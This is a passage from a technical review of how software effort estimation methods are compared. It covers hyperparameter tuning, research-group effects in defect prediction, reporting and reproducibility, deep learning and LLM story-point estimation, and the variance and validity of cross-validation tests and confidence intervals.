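For small data sets, having too few projects is usually the bigger problem. Suppose one of two settings is truly better by 0.2 standard deviations of the paired differences. A search picks the better setting about 95% of the time with 69 projects, but only about 80% of the time with 17. Picking the best of 20 settings is harder still. Nested cross-validation includes the effect of bad choices in its score but does not improve the choices themselves. A tuned method can therefore score worse than the same method with its default settings.

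Cawley and Talbot likewise expect the problem to be worst when there are few cases and many settings. For very small data sets, they prefer to avoid choosing settings, for instance by averaging over them in a Bayesian model. In effort prediction, a researcher could fix the number of analogies at three before looking at the data. This takes no extra computation and prevents the researcher from picking a number that does well on that data set only by chance.

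With nested cross-validation, the researcher must also decide how thoroughly to search each method's settings. Trying the same number of settings for every method is not obviously fair, since in Song and colleagues' study analogy had one parameter to adjust and a neural network had four. Skill also matters, because the researcher has to judge which settings are worth trying.

### Does the research group matter more than the algorithm?

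If tuning and skill matter so much, different research groups should get different results even with the same algorithms. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher bias*, looked for this effect in defect prediction, the task of identifying software modules that contain faults. They collected 600 results from 42 studies by 23 research groups and converted them to a common accuracy score. They then divided the score's variance among four factors: the research group, the data set, the code measurements used as inputs ("metrics"), and the algorithm.

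| Factor | Share of variance in the joint model | Share when it is the only factor |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Data set | 11.2% | 31.0% |
| Metrics | 5.2% | 12.4% |
| Algorithm | 1.3% | 8.2% |

Another 6.6% came from the interaction between group and algorithm, meaning that an algorithm's relative performance depended on who used it. This was five times the algorithm's own share. Such an interaction would be expected if groups tune some algorithms better than others. Shepperd and colleagues concluded that "it matters more who does the work than what is done."

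Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, replied that the data could not separate the effect of a research group from the effects of the data sets and metrics it used. Of the 23 groups, 13 had used only one family of data sets. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible), research group had an association of 0.65 with metrics and 0.56 with data set. When factors overlap like this, the analysis assigns their shared variance to whichever factor the analyst enters first.

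In the published figures, group and data set together explain 42.2% of the variance. When group is entered first, 31.0% is attributed to group and 11.2% to data set. Data set alone also explains 31.0%, so entering it first would reverse the two shares. About 20% of the variance could therefore be attributed to either factor, depending on which is entered first.

To hold the data constant, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues analysed only the 126 results on data from the Eclipse software project, which came from seven research groups. Group and metrics were too closely associated to include in the same model, so they fitted two. They measured each factor's effect by partial eta-squared, which is the variance the factor explains divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance. The first model gave values of 0.127 for group and 0.122 for algorithm. The second gave 0.235 for metrics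 and 0.113 for algorithm, and it fitted the results better. They concluded that the choice of metrics mattered more than the group.

Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, objected that the Eclipse results were only 21% of the evidence. They repeated the analysis on the larger set of 351 results that 14 groups obtained from NASA data.

| Share of variance | Eclipse (126 results) | NASA (351 results) |
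|---|---|---|
| Research group | 3.6% | 21.2% |
| Metrics | 17.8% | the same in all studies |
| Algorithm | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The NASA result is strong evidence that groups differ even when they use the same kind of data and the same metrics, although the NASA data are a family of data sets and the groups may have used different ones. The Eclipse result is marked as significant in the rejoinder, but it adds little evidence because seven groups would explain about 5% of the variance among 126 results by chance alone.

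Neither side showed that researchers are biased in the ordinary sense of favouring one method. Shepperd and colleagues accept that differences between research groups probably reflect many things, including expertise and preferred ways of analysing data. They recommend joint studies, in which an expert in each method applies it, and blind analysis, in which the analyst doesn't know which results belong to which method. A significance test within one study cannot detect differences between research groups, because every result in that study comes from the same people.

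### What a study should report

Readers can judge whether a comparison was fair only if they know how the researcher configured and evaluated every method, including the rivals.

| What to report | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| Settings tried for each method | Whether the rival had a reasonable range, or only a poor default such as one analogy |
| Search budget for each method | How much of the winner's lead could be the luck of a longer search |
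| Selection rule (which score, on which projects) | Whether the held-out projects influenced the choice, and whether the tuning aimed at the reported measure |
| Random seeds | Whether the same code gives the same numbers, and whether other seeds change the conclusion |
| Splits, project by project | Whether both methods had the same training sets, and whether duplicates or projects from one company were on both sides |
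| Preprocessing | Whether the researcher selected features or removed outliers before splitting the data, and whether the regression used suitable transformations |
| Data version | Whether two studies that name the same data set used the same projects |
| Error of each method on each project | Whether the test result is right, and whether another test, another measure or a clustered standard error would change it |

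The version of a data set matters because studies may include different projects. With the Desharnais data, some studies used all 81 projects and others used the 77 without missing values. Leandro Minku and Xin Yao also removed three outliers, leaving 74. Song and colleagues set a better example by printing the order of the projects in the Kitchenham data and explaining how they filled in missing values.

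The errors for each project are the most useful item, and for 77 projects they fit in a small file. Whigham and his co-authors could not calculate their preferred accuracy measure for Minku and Yao's models because they did not have the individual errors. For the 2014 hybrid method, they had to read the average errors off a bar chart.

### Why nobody can reproduce the 1997 study

A study's data and software must remain available if others are to reproduce it. In his 2025 retrospective, Shepperd explains that nobody can now reproduce his 1997 comparison of analogy with regression, even though he and Schofield tried to share their data and code. Some of the data sets are no longer available because the web addresses that hosted them stopped working. The analogy tool, ANGEL, was a Visual Basic program for Windows NT and 95 that relied on purchased components, and it no longer runs. A later Java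 version still exists, but it has been changed too much to give exactly the same results.

The study used leave-one-out cross-validation, so the original data and a working copy of the software would probably have been enough to repeat the main comparison. A file of the predicted and actual effort for the 275 projects would have stayed useful for longer, because researchers would not need ANGEL to calculate the MAR, run a paired test or look for single projects that determined the result.

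Shepperd recommends permanent archives such as Zenodo and the Open Science Framework, and software containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. He also recommends registering the analysis plan in advance. An archive alone would not show how many other analyses the researchers had tried.

### Deep learning and language models

Agile teams now often estimate small tasks instead of whole projects. They measure effort in story points, a relative scale that each team sets for itself. In 2019, Choetkiertikul and colleagues introduced Deep-SE, a neural network that predicts story points from a task's title and description. They tested it on 23,313 tasks from 16 open-source projects and reported that it was more accurate in every case than an older text-based method, random guessing, and always predicting the mean or median.

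In *Agile Effort Estimation*, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) repeated the comparison with the same baselines on the original data and on 31,960 tasks from 26 further projects. They reported mean and median absolute error and standardised accuracy. Deep-SE was significantly better than the median in 8 of 42 cases and than the older method in 9 of 32. If it had been exactly as good as the median everywhere, a two-sided 5% test would have produced about one significant win in 42, so Deep-SE probably has an advantage on some projects. A separate study of 4,727 tasks at a healthcare company also found Deep-SE significantly better than the simple baselines, with a small effect size.

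The replication also found that training the lower layers of the network on 50,000 additional tasks did not significantly improve accuracy. The original study had treated this setting, which takes many hours of training, as important. Tawosi and colleagues could not repeat the part of the original study on adjusted story points because the published files lacked the data and the details of how to extract them.

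In 2022, Fu and Tantithamthavorn reported that GPT2SP, a system that uses a small language model, had 6 to 47% less error than Deep-SE when trained and tested within the same project. Because the code was public, Tawosi and colleagues were able to find and fix a mistake in how it calculated the mean absolute error. A statistical test on the uncorrected errors could not have revealed this mistake. After the fix, GPT2SP was more accurate than both Deep-SE and the median on only 6 of 16 projects. The difference was significant on three projects against the median and on two against Deep-SE, and four of these five effects were negligible.

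Researchers have since tried general-purpose language models that need no training on the team's own tasks. Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, tested four models on the 16 projects from the Deep-SE study: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2. Without any examples, the models predicted story points better than supervised deep learning models trained on 80% of the data. Five examples from the same project improved the predictions further.

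Shetty and colleagues report many of the settings a reader needs. They give the prompts and exact model names, use the same splits as the GPT2SP study, and publish their code and data. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. They also describe how the program handles badly formatted answers, which can include taking the first whole number between 1 and 20 as the estimate. A reader would need to know how often this happened, because it can make a failed answer look like a valid prediction.

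Their accuracy measures are correlations between predicted and actual story points, which do not show how large the errors are. If four tasks have 1, 2, 3 and 5 points and a model predicts 3, 6, 9 and 15, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the mean absolute error is 5.5 points. Always predicting the median, 2.5, gives an error of 1.25, but the correlation is undefined because the prediction never changes. A language model whose predictions correlate better than a trained model's may therefore still fail to have a smaller error than always predicting the median, as Deep-SE mostly did.

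A language model may also have learned some of the held-out tasks and their story points, because the 16 projects are open source and the data set has been public for years. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing on tasks created after the model's training ended.

A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model, which recreates the problem that Shepperd had with ANGEL. If researchers publish each model's raw answer for every task, others can still recalculate the errors and run a paired test after the model is gone.

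## What repeating the cross-validation can add (from 2012)

A published file of errors usually comes from one random division of the projects into folds. Researchers often repeat the cross-validation with other divisions and average the results. How much this helps depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

### Split noise and sampling noise

A cross-validated error varies for two reasons. Sampling noise comes from having these projects and not others from the same population. Split noise comes from dividing them at random. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, show that the average of R independent repeats of k-fold cross-validation has the variance

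Var = V_sampling + V_split / R

where V_split is the split noise of a single run. Suppose that, for the difference in MAR between two procedures, V_sampling is 900 and V_split is 300, in squared hours. The standard error is 34.6 hours after one run and 30.5 hours after ten repeats. It can never fall below 30 hours, however many repeats the researcher adds.

### Early warnings

Vanwinckelen and Blockeel tested whether repetition brings the estimate closer to the truth in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation* (2012). They treated nine large public data sets as populations and drew a sample of 200 or 1,000 cases from each. They ran ten-fold cross-validation on every sample for two classifiers, a decision tree and naive Bayes, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy. They then trained each classifier on the whole sample and measured its accuracy on the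 rest of the population. The table shows how many of the 18 intervals contained that accuracy.

| Ten-fold runs | Samples of 200 | Samples of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 | 2 | 5 |

Repeating the cross-validation narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the true value. On one sample of 200, the interval for the decision tree's accuracy shrank from 65.8–78.2% to 71.0–73.3% after 30 runs and no longer contained the true accuracy of 76.1%. The widths match a formula that treats 30 tests of the same 200 cases as 6,000 separate cases.

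Some of the misses have other causes. Cross-validation trains each model on only 90% of the sample, so it tends to understate the accuracy of a model trained on all of it. The intervals were also meant to cover the accuracy of one fitted model, which can differ from the average accuracy of models fitted by the same procedure.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the same problem for brain-imaging studies. The median sample size across 642 such studies was 89. He simulated data on which a linear classifier is about 75% accurate, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. The table shows, in percentage points, the error bars a researcher would calculate from the spread across folds and the range that actually contained about 90% of the errors.

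| Cases | Leave-one-out, calculated | Leave-one-out, actual | 50 random splits, calculated | 50 random splits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

With 50 random splits, the actual errors were about a fifth to a third smaller than with leave-one-out, but the calculated error bars were about a quarter as wide as they should have been. Varoquaux suggested ignoring the calculated bars and assuming roughly ±15 points for 30 cases, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. These figures are for the accuracy of one classifier, and a paired comparison of two can be more precise.

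He also repeated the simulation with an ideal classifier that used the true rule instead of learning from the data. The errors were much the same, and leave-one-out gave the same results as random splits. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from which cases were available for testing, so splitting them differently cannot remove it.

### Results that change with the number of folds and repeats

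In *Statistical variability in comparing accuracy of neuroimaging based classification models* (2025), Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues examined how the choice of folds and repeats affects significance. To build pairs of classifiers in which neither had a better algorithm, they trained a logistic regression in each fold and made two altered copies, one by adding a random vector to its coefficients and the other by subtracting the same vector. They used three data sets, with 222 to 500 people in each class, and ran 100 comparisons for every combination of folds and repeats.

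On the largest data set, the share of significant results from a paired t test was on average 49 percentage points higher with ten repeats of the cross-validation than with a single run. It was 7 points higher with 50 folds than with two. The corrected t test gave higher p-values overall, but on all three data sets they were still lower with 50 folds than with two.

Some of the significant differences were probably real, so these shares are not pure Type I error rates. Jafrasteh and colleagues used the same random vector in every fold of a comparison, and a particular vector can make one copy truly more accurate than the other. But repeating the cross-validation adds no people to the data, so it cannot justify such a large increase in significant results.

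They also compared five ordinary classifiers using four tests, each with 25 combinations of folds and repeats. On the largest data set, nearly all of the ten pairs of classifiers differed significantly in some of the 100 analyses, but none did in all of them. A researcher could therefore usually get the desired result by trying several combinations.

In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two procedures that were equally good by design. They made two copies of a data set, scrambled the outcomes of the same share of cases separately in each copy, and trained the same algorithm on both. Across 420 scenarios, uncorrected tests gave false positives about 19% of the time after one ten-fold run and 77% after 30 repeats. If the results of any two folds have a correlation of 0.1, the formula behind the corrected t test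 predicts 15% and 74%. Zeng and colleagues also found 210 recent studies in high-impact journals that had tested cross-validated differences and described the test clearly enough to assess. Of these, 97% had ignored the dependence between folds.

### Each case counts twice

O'Connell and Speiser's theory explains why some ways of splitting the data produce more noise than others. Every case affects the estimate when it is tested, and again when it helps to train the models that predict other cases. Let vᵢ be case i's share of all the tests and wᵢ its share of all the training. Each set of shares adds up to one. If the joint effects of several cases are small, the variance is approximately

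σ_V² Σvᵢ² + σ_T² Σwᵢ² + 2γ Σvᵢwᵢ

Here σ_V² measures how much cases differ in how hard they are to predict, σ_T² measures how much they differ in their effect on the fitted models, and γ is the covariance of the two. The full identity adds terms for the joint effects of two or more cases and is exact at every sample size.

The variance is lowest when all cases have equal shares. K-fold cross-validation makes every share 1/n, because it tests each case once and trains on it k − 1 times. The variance is therefore about (σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ)/n, whatever the number of folds.

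Random splits use the cases unequally. If a researcher draws ten random splits and holds out a tenth of the data each time, about 35% of the cases are never tested and 26% are tested more than once. For S splits that train on a share p of the data and test on the remaining share q, the unequal use adds

(1/(nS)) × [ (p/q) σ_V² + (q/p) σ_T² − 2γ ]

to the variance. With ten splits and p = 0.9, the part of this penalty that comes from testing is 90% of σ_V²/n, which nearly doubles the variance if the training effects are small.

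An exact comparison is possible for the simplest model, which predicts the average effort of the training projects for every new project. The table gives the standard error of the mean squared error as a percentage of the variance of effort, for 80 projects with normally distributed effort.

| Scheme | Models fitted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fold, once | 2 | 17.1% |
| Ten-fold, once | 10 | 16.2% |
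| Ten-fold, ten repeats | 100 | 16.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 80 | 16.1% |
| Ten random splits, a tenth held out | 10 | 22.2% |
| 100 random splits, a tenth held out | 100 | 16.8% |

Repeating ten-fold cross-validation adds almost nothing here, because the results of separate runs on the same 80 projects would vary with a standard deviation of only 1.2%, about a fourteenth of the true standard error. Even 100 random splits are slightly worse than a single ten-fold run.

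Leave-one-out has no split noise. O'Connell and Speiser show that it also has the lowest variance of any k-fold scheme, apart from very small terms, provided sampling noise does not increase with training set size. Many researchers believe instead that its estimates vary a lot because its training sets overlap so heavily. A researcher who can run only 50 fits should run 50-fold cross-validation once rather than ten-fold five times, if a further condition on how pairs of cases interact also holds.

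The theory was checked on simulated data sets of 250 to 1,000 cases, with a smoothing method that averages the outcomes of nearby cases. The measured variances ranged from 0.8% below the predicted values to 6% above them. With 250 cases, the variance of the mean squared error fell steadily as the number of folds rose from two to five to ten, and was lowest with leave-one-out.

Varoquaux's results suggest the opposite, since leave-one-out had larger actual errors than 50 random splits at every sample size. However, he measured how far each estimate was from one fitted model's accuracy, whereas the theory concerns the procedure's average error. His classifier also used at least 100 features, often with few cases, so the conditions under which leave-one-out has the lowest variance may not have held.

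The training effects accounted for 45% of the approximate variance in one of O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, which scored predicted probabilities by their squared error. A standard error based only on the spread of the individual held-out errors leaves these effects out. That omission may help explain why Zeng and colleagues found a false positive rate of 38% on one data set when they tested the individual errors from a single ten-fold run.

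### Sample gain

In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) advise researchers to "split repeatedly", which seems to contradict the table above. They measure the benefit by the sample gain, which is how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to give an estimate as precise as the average over K splits.

In the main simulation, each split used 1,000 cases for training and 250 for testing. After 200 random splits, the gain was 4.8 for ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients, and about 10 for a small neural network. It reached 15 for random features, which fits a ridge regression to randomly generated transformations of the inputs. On real data (tissue images and Yelp reviews), 20 splits gave gains of up to about 11. In a simulation with only five to ten training cases, 20 splits were still equivalent to a test set 2.2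 to 4.0 times as large.

An approximate formula from Eve and colleagues explains why the gains differ so much:

gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

The redundancy ω is the share of data held out for testing, multiplied by the correlation between two fitted models' errors on the same cases. Suppose each split holds out 20% of the data. If all the fitted models make the same errors, ω is 0.2 and the gain levels off at five, because the splits together can test at most five times as many different cases as one split. Ridge regression comes close to this limit.

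For random features, a gain of 15 implies a correlation of only about 0.3. Each fit uses new random features and is wrong on different cases, so averaging over many fits also reduces the effect of chance in any single fit. A researcher can estimate ω after three to five splits and stop early if ω is high.

Much of the apparent conflict with O'Connell and Speiser arises because Eve and colleagues start from a single split, which tests only a fifth of the data. By their formula, five random splits give ridge regression a gain of 2.8, and 200 give 4.9. One run of five-fold cross-validation tests every case once and should achieve nearly all of the gain from 200 splits with only five fits.

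The two papers also measure different kinds of error. O'Connell and Speiser measure how far an estimate is from the procedure's average error over all possible training sets, so their variance includes the effect of having these particular training cases. They hold a procedure's internal randomness fixed or average it out. Eve and colleagues subtract each fitted model's true error before calculating the variance, which removes differences in quality between the models. The remaining variance is mostly noise from testing, including the effect of a network's random starting weights. A gain of 15 therefore does not mean that the researcher knows as much about the procedure as they would with 15 times as many cases.

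For a deterministic procedure such as ordinary regression or estimation by analogy, leave-one-out or a few repeats of ten-fold cross-validation is usually enough. Repeats are more useful for neural networks and other unstable procedures. With these, the joint effects of several cases can be large, and according to O'Connell and Speiser's theory, repetition can then noticeably reduce the variance.

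### Why more splits do not make the test more powerful

Eve and colleagues also tested whether extra splits help to compare procedures. They trained three neural networks, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet101, on small sets of tissue images, and used about 245,000 other images to find out which was really more accurate. They repeated each comparison on 50 small data sets. For four of the comparisons, the table shows the share of data sets on which cross-validation put the better network first and the share on which the corrected t test found it significantly better.

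| Networks | Training images | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Significant, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 | 240 | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| DenseNet121 and WideResNet101 | 80 | 70% | 100% | 6% |
| MobileNetV2 and WideResNet101 | 400 | 78% | 100% | 10% |
| DenseNet121 and WideResNet101 | 640 | 76% | 100% | 32% |

There was a real difference in 14 of the 15 comparisons. With 20 splits, the test never detected it in nine of those 14, and its power reached about 30% in only two. Adding splits stopped increasing the power after about five or ten splits at most.

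The correction causes this limit, because the corrected standard error soon stops shrinking as splits are added. With 20% of the data held out, as in these experiments, the test assumes a correlation of 0.2 between splits. The correlation may be much lower for unstable networks, because much of the variation between splits comes from training and averages out. If the true correlation were 0.07, the test would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 1.8 after many splits. The corrected test can therefore be too strict for unstable networks, even though their instability makes extra splits useful for estimation.

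A researcher cannot simply use a smaller correction. O'Connell and Speiser show that it can be too large or too small, depending on how the training cases affect the errors.

Eve and colleagues checked for false positives by comparing each network with itself on different splits of the same data. The test gave a significant result less than 3% of the time on average. This is weak evidence that the test is valid, because a network has no advantage over itself on any data set. Two different networks that are equally good in general can still differ on the images in one data set, and averaging 20 splits would then rank one of them first quite consistently, as it would if that network were better in general.

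## When a confidence interval for the difference is valid (from 2020)

The corrected t test assumes a value for the correlation between splits. Since 2020, statisticians have worked out when cross-validation results can give a valid confidence interval without this assumption. Whether the interval is valid depends on how much a single training case can change the predictions and on which error the interval is meant to cover.

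### An interval from one cross-validation run

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved that if replacing one training case barely changes the predictions, the cross-validated error is approximately normal in large samples. The spread of the individual held-out errors then gives a valid interval. For two models with paired differences dᵢ on n projects and mean difference d̄, the 95% interval is

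d̄ ± 1.96 σ̂/√n, where σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

With leave-one-out cross-validation, this interval is almost the same as the ordinary paired t interval on the projects' errors. The t interval divides by n − 1 instead of n and uses a slightly larger critical value, which makes it 4.5% wider with 40 projects and less than 2% wider with 100. The difference is larger with only ten projects, as in the first section's example, where the new formula gives 24.5 to 107.5 hours in B's favour and the t interval is about 16 to 116. The 2020 result therefore mainly justifies a familiar calculation.

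The justification depends on a stability condition. Suppose one project in the training set is replaced by another from the same population, and consider how this changes the difference in error between the two models on a new project. Part of the change may be the same for all new projects. This part does no harm, because it moves the interval's target by the same amount. Let γ be the mean square of what remains, and let σ² be the variance across projects of the difference in error, averaged over training sets. The condition is that

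r = nγ/σ²

approaches zero as n grows. For a single procedure, σ² usually settles at a positive value, so γ has to shrink faster than 1/n.

This does not conflict with Bengio and Grandvalet's proof that no variance estimator is unbiased for all data, because the new result holds only for stable procedures and large samples.

### Simulated error rates

Bayle and colleagues tested the method on particle physics and flight delay data. They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes between 700 and 11,000 cases and compared the new interval with older methods. Intervals from the uncorrected t test on repeated random splits contained the true error far too rarely. All the others, including those from the corrected t test and 5×2 cv, contained it close to 95% of the time, even with 700 cases. The new interval was the narrowest.

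In the main comparisons of two algorithms, every test had a Type I error rate below 5%, and the new test was the most powerful. But the error rates are weak evidence, because they measure how often a test favoured the algorithm that was usually worse. That mistake is easier to avoid than finding a difference between two equally good algorithms.

Bayle and colleagues had also chosen stable settings, such as trees with a single split. When they allowed trees six levels deep and reduced a neural network's regularisation by a factor of a million, the false positive rate exceeded 5% for every test except one, which used a single hold-out set. The confidence intervals for the error of each unstable procedure on its own were still good.

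### Which error the interval covers

A cross-validation study can have three different targets:

| Target | Who needs it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the models fitted in this cross-validation run | Usually nobody directly | Bayle and colleagues (2020) |
| Error of the one model fitted to all the data | A company that will use the model | Bates and colleagues |
| Expected error of the procedure over all training sets of that size | A researcher recommending a method | Austern and Zhou (2020) |

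The interval of Bayle and colleagues treats the fitted models as given. If one huge project distorts most of them, the interval shows how well the distorted models would predict new projects. It does not account for the possibility that another sample might have no such project and produce better models.

Morgane Austern and Wenda Zhou also proved in 2020 that the cross-validated error is approximately normal, but centered on the procedure's expected error. O'Connell and Speiser explain that the variance in this result includes the variation between fitted models. In one of their simulations, training effects made up 45% of the total variance. If the variation between models is that large, a nominal 95% interval based only on the held-out errors contains the expected error about 85% of the time.

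Austern and Zhou's approach needs stronger stability, and its variance estimate requires repeated leave-one-out runs on data sets half the original size. Bates and colleagues consider this computationally infeasible for most procedures.

The targets are nearly the same for a least-squares regression that has few coefficients and plenty of data and is judged by squared error. The best coefficients minimise the expected squared error, so small errors in the coefficients have little effect on it. This argument does not apply to a regression fitted to the logarithm of effort and judged by its MAR in hours. Its coefficients do not minimise the MAR, so its accuracy can vary noticeably from one training set to another.

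### Nested intervals

Bates and colleagues found that the same simple formula, applied to a single model's error, could give intervals that were far too narrow in small samples. With 90 cases and 1,000 features, nominal 90% intervals for a sparse logistic regression missed the true error 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to cover it 90% of the time.

Their solution measures how far cross-validation is from the truth by repeating it on part of the data. They call it nested cross-validation, although its purpose is to measure uncertainty, not to tune a procedure. For each of ten folds, the researcher

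1. sets the fold aside and cross-validates the procedure on the other nine;
2. trains one model on all nine and calculates its average error on the fold set aside;
3. squares the gap between the two results;
4. subtracts the estimated variance of the average in step 2, which is itself noisy because it comes from a single fold.

The average of these results over many random divisions estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation. For example, if the average squared gap is 5,000 squared hours and the noise from the small folds accounts for 3,600, the remainder is 1,400. Bates and colleagues multiply this by 9/10 to adjust for the smaller sample, and the square root gives a standard error of about 35 hours.

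The subtraction can give a poor estimate when both numbers are large and imprecise, as they would be with 40 projects split into folds of four. Bates and colleagues therefore keep the standard error between the simple estimate and √10 times that estimate.

The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals for the error of the final fitted model. The last column compares the average widths.

| Procedure | Cases | Features | Simple interval | Nested interval | Nested width ÷ simple width |
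|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100 | 20 | 82% | 92% | 1.2 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 90 | 1,000 | 72% | 87% | 1.5 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 200 | 1,000 | 79% | 92% | 1.7 |
| Sparse linear regression | 50 | 500 | 78% | 88% | 1.3 |
| Sparse linear regression | 100 | 500 | 73% | 95% | 1.9 |

Effort data sets rarely have hundreds of features, but the simple interval also did poorly for ordinary regression with 20 features and fewer than 400 cases. In that experiment, the nested interval had good coverage at every sample size but was somewhat too wide in the smallest samples.

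The method needs far more computing than ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, which takes ten model fits. Each random division into ten folds takes 100 fits, and Bates and colleagues used 200 divisions, or 20,000 fits in all. At one minute per fit, that takes about two weeks.

The method was tested only on the error of a single model. Its reasoning also holds for paired differences, so a researcher could use it to compare two models, but the coverage results don't show how well it would work for that.

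### When two procedures are nearly the same

The confidence intervals for the unstable trees and networks were good for each model individually but not for the difference between models. Bayle, Janson and Mackey proved in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2026, first released in 2025) that this can happen even with simple procedures that are stable on their own.

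They studied the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, and a closely related method called soft-thresholding, which moves each ordinary regression coefficient towards zero by λ/n, stopping at zero. They compared two versions with slightly different penalties, λ and λ + δ, where λ grows no faster than √n and δ stays roughly constant. The data were as favourable as possible, with a truly linear relationship, independent features and normally distributed noise, but at least one feature had no effect.

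| Quantity | Soft-thresholding alone | Two penalties compared |
|---|---|---|
| Variance σ² | Constant | Proportional to 1/n² |
| Instability γ | Proportional to 1/n² | Proportional to 1/n^2.5 |
| Ratio r = nγ/σ² | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to √n |

The theorem gives these rates as lower bounds on γ and r for the comparison, and simulations suggest that they are the actual rates. If the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 cases, r falls by a factor of 100 for a single procedure but rises tenfold for the comparison. Both models become more stable, but the difference between them shrinks so quickly that the remaining instability grows relative to it.

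The useless features cause the problem because, when λ is near √n, their estimated coefficients are typically about as large as the threshold, and whether they survive is a matter of chance. If a coefficient survives in both versions, the two versions differ by δ/n. If it survives in neither, they do not differ. Replacing one training case changes a coefficient by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the probability that it crosses the threshold is proportional to 1/√n. The mean squared change is therefore proportional to (1/n²) × (1/√n), the rate in the table.

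In the simulations, four of ten features had an effect and the total sample size ranged from 100 to 100,000. The cross-validated difference between models was roughly normally distributed, but it varied more than the formula predicts. The confidence intervals for the difference contained the true value much less often than they should have, even with 100,000 cases, while the intervals for a single Lasso model were accurate. Choosing the penalty by inner cross-validation led to the same conclusion.

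Some comparisons of similar procedures are stable. In the simulations, this was true of two ridge regressions, which set no coefficients to zero, and of soft-thresholding when every feature had an effect.

The problem also affects procedures without a threshold. Suppose a researcher uses leave-one-out and squared error to compare a regression on size alone with a regression on size and one useless, unrelated feature. Let z be the useless feature's estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. In a large sample with constant noise, the cross-validated difference differs from its target by about |z| − 1/|z| estimated standard errors. The 95% interval therefore contains the target only if |z| is between 0.42 and 2.38, which happens about 66% of the time, and adding more projects would not improve that rate.

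Nearly all the misses occur when the estimated coefficient is close to zero. The two models then make almost identical predictions, so the interval is extremely narrow. It exaggerates the harm done by the useless feature, but a test would almost never lead someone to choose the wrong model.

Bayle and colleagues leave open whether relative instability always makes the interval invalid or which other comparisons it affects. They advise researchers to verify relative stability before using the interval. This requires knowing how the procedures work, because earlier research, as described by Luo and Barber, found fundamental limits on establishing a procedure's stability just by running it on data.

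### What a test can establish without assumptions

Luo and Barber asked how much a test could reveal about a procedure if the test had to be valid for every procedure and every population. The researcher may run the procedure any number of times, on real or simulated data, but the test cannot use knowledge of how the procedure works.

If errors have no upper limit, as with absolute residuals in hours, such a test is useless. Luo and Barber proved that a 5% test of whether a procedure's expected error is below some threshold gives a positive result at most 5% of the time, however accurate the procedure is. They say comparing two procedures is not meaningful in this setting for the same reason. A rare kind of project, absent from the data, could have errors large enough to determine the average error.

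A comparison with a bounded score is possible but needs a lot of data. Suppose the score is how often B is closer than A minus how often A is closer than B. Let Δ be the expected score, N the number of projects available and n the size of the training sets in question. When N is large and the highest possible score is 1, the power of a one-sided 5% test is at most about

5% × (1 + Δ)^(N/n)

The exponent is roughly the number of separate training sets that the data can be divided into. Luo and Barber showed that a simple test can nearly reach the corresponding limit when judging one procedure whose predictions are scored only as right or wrong. The test divides the data into separate batches, trains on all but one case in each, and tests on the remaining case. Cross-validation and other ways of reusing the data can do little better without further assumptions.

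Suppose B is closer than A on 65% of projects, so Δ is 0.3, and a researcher with 77 projects wants to compare procedures trained on 69. The exact bound, which is looser for small N, limits the power to about 9%. Reaching 80% power would take at least about 650 projects. By contrast, with two fixed models and 77 new projects, an ordinary one-sided sign test would have about 80% power.

Assuming that the procedures are stable removes this limit only if the stability is so strong that models from different training sets all have nearly the same error. The researcher can then test the fitted models and draw the same conclusion about the procedures. With weaker stability, the limit is exactly the same as with no stability assumption.

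The corrected t test can still work well in particular simulations. Luo and Barber's result rules out a test that is both valid for every procedure and powerful with limited data. To draw conclusions about procedures from data on 77 projects, a researcher therefore has to argue for specific assumptions.

### Forty or a hundred projects

The stability condition is most plausible for a regression with few coefficients and suitably transformed variables. In least squares, a project's held-out error is its ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h is its leverage, a measure of how unusual its features are. Suppose 39 projects have similar sizes and the 40th is ten standard deviations above their average. In a regression on size alone, the 40th project has a leverage of about 0.73, so its held-out error is about 3.7 times its ordinary residual. Removing it changes the model considerably. If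 taking logarithms brings it to within three standard deviations of the others' average, the factor falls to about 1.3.

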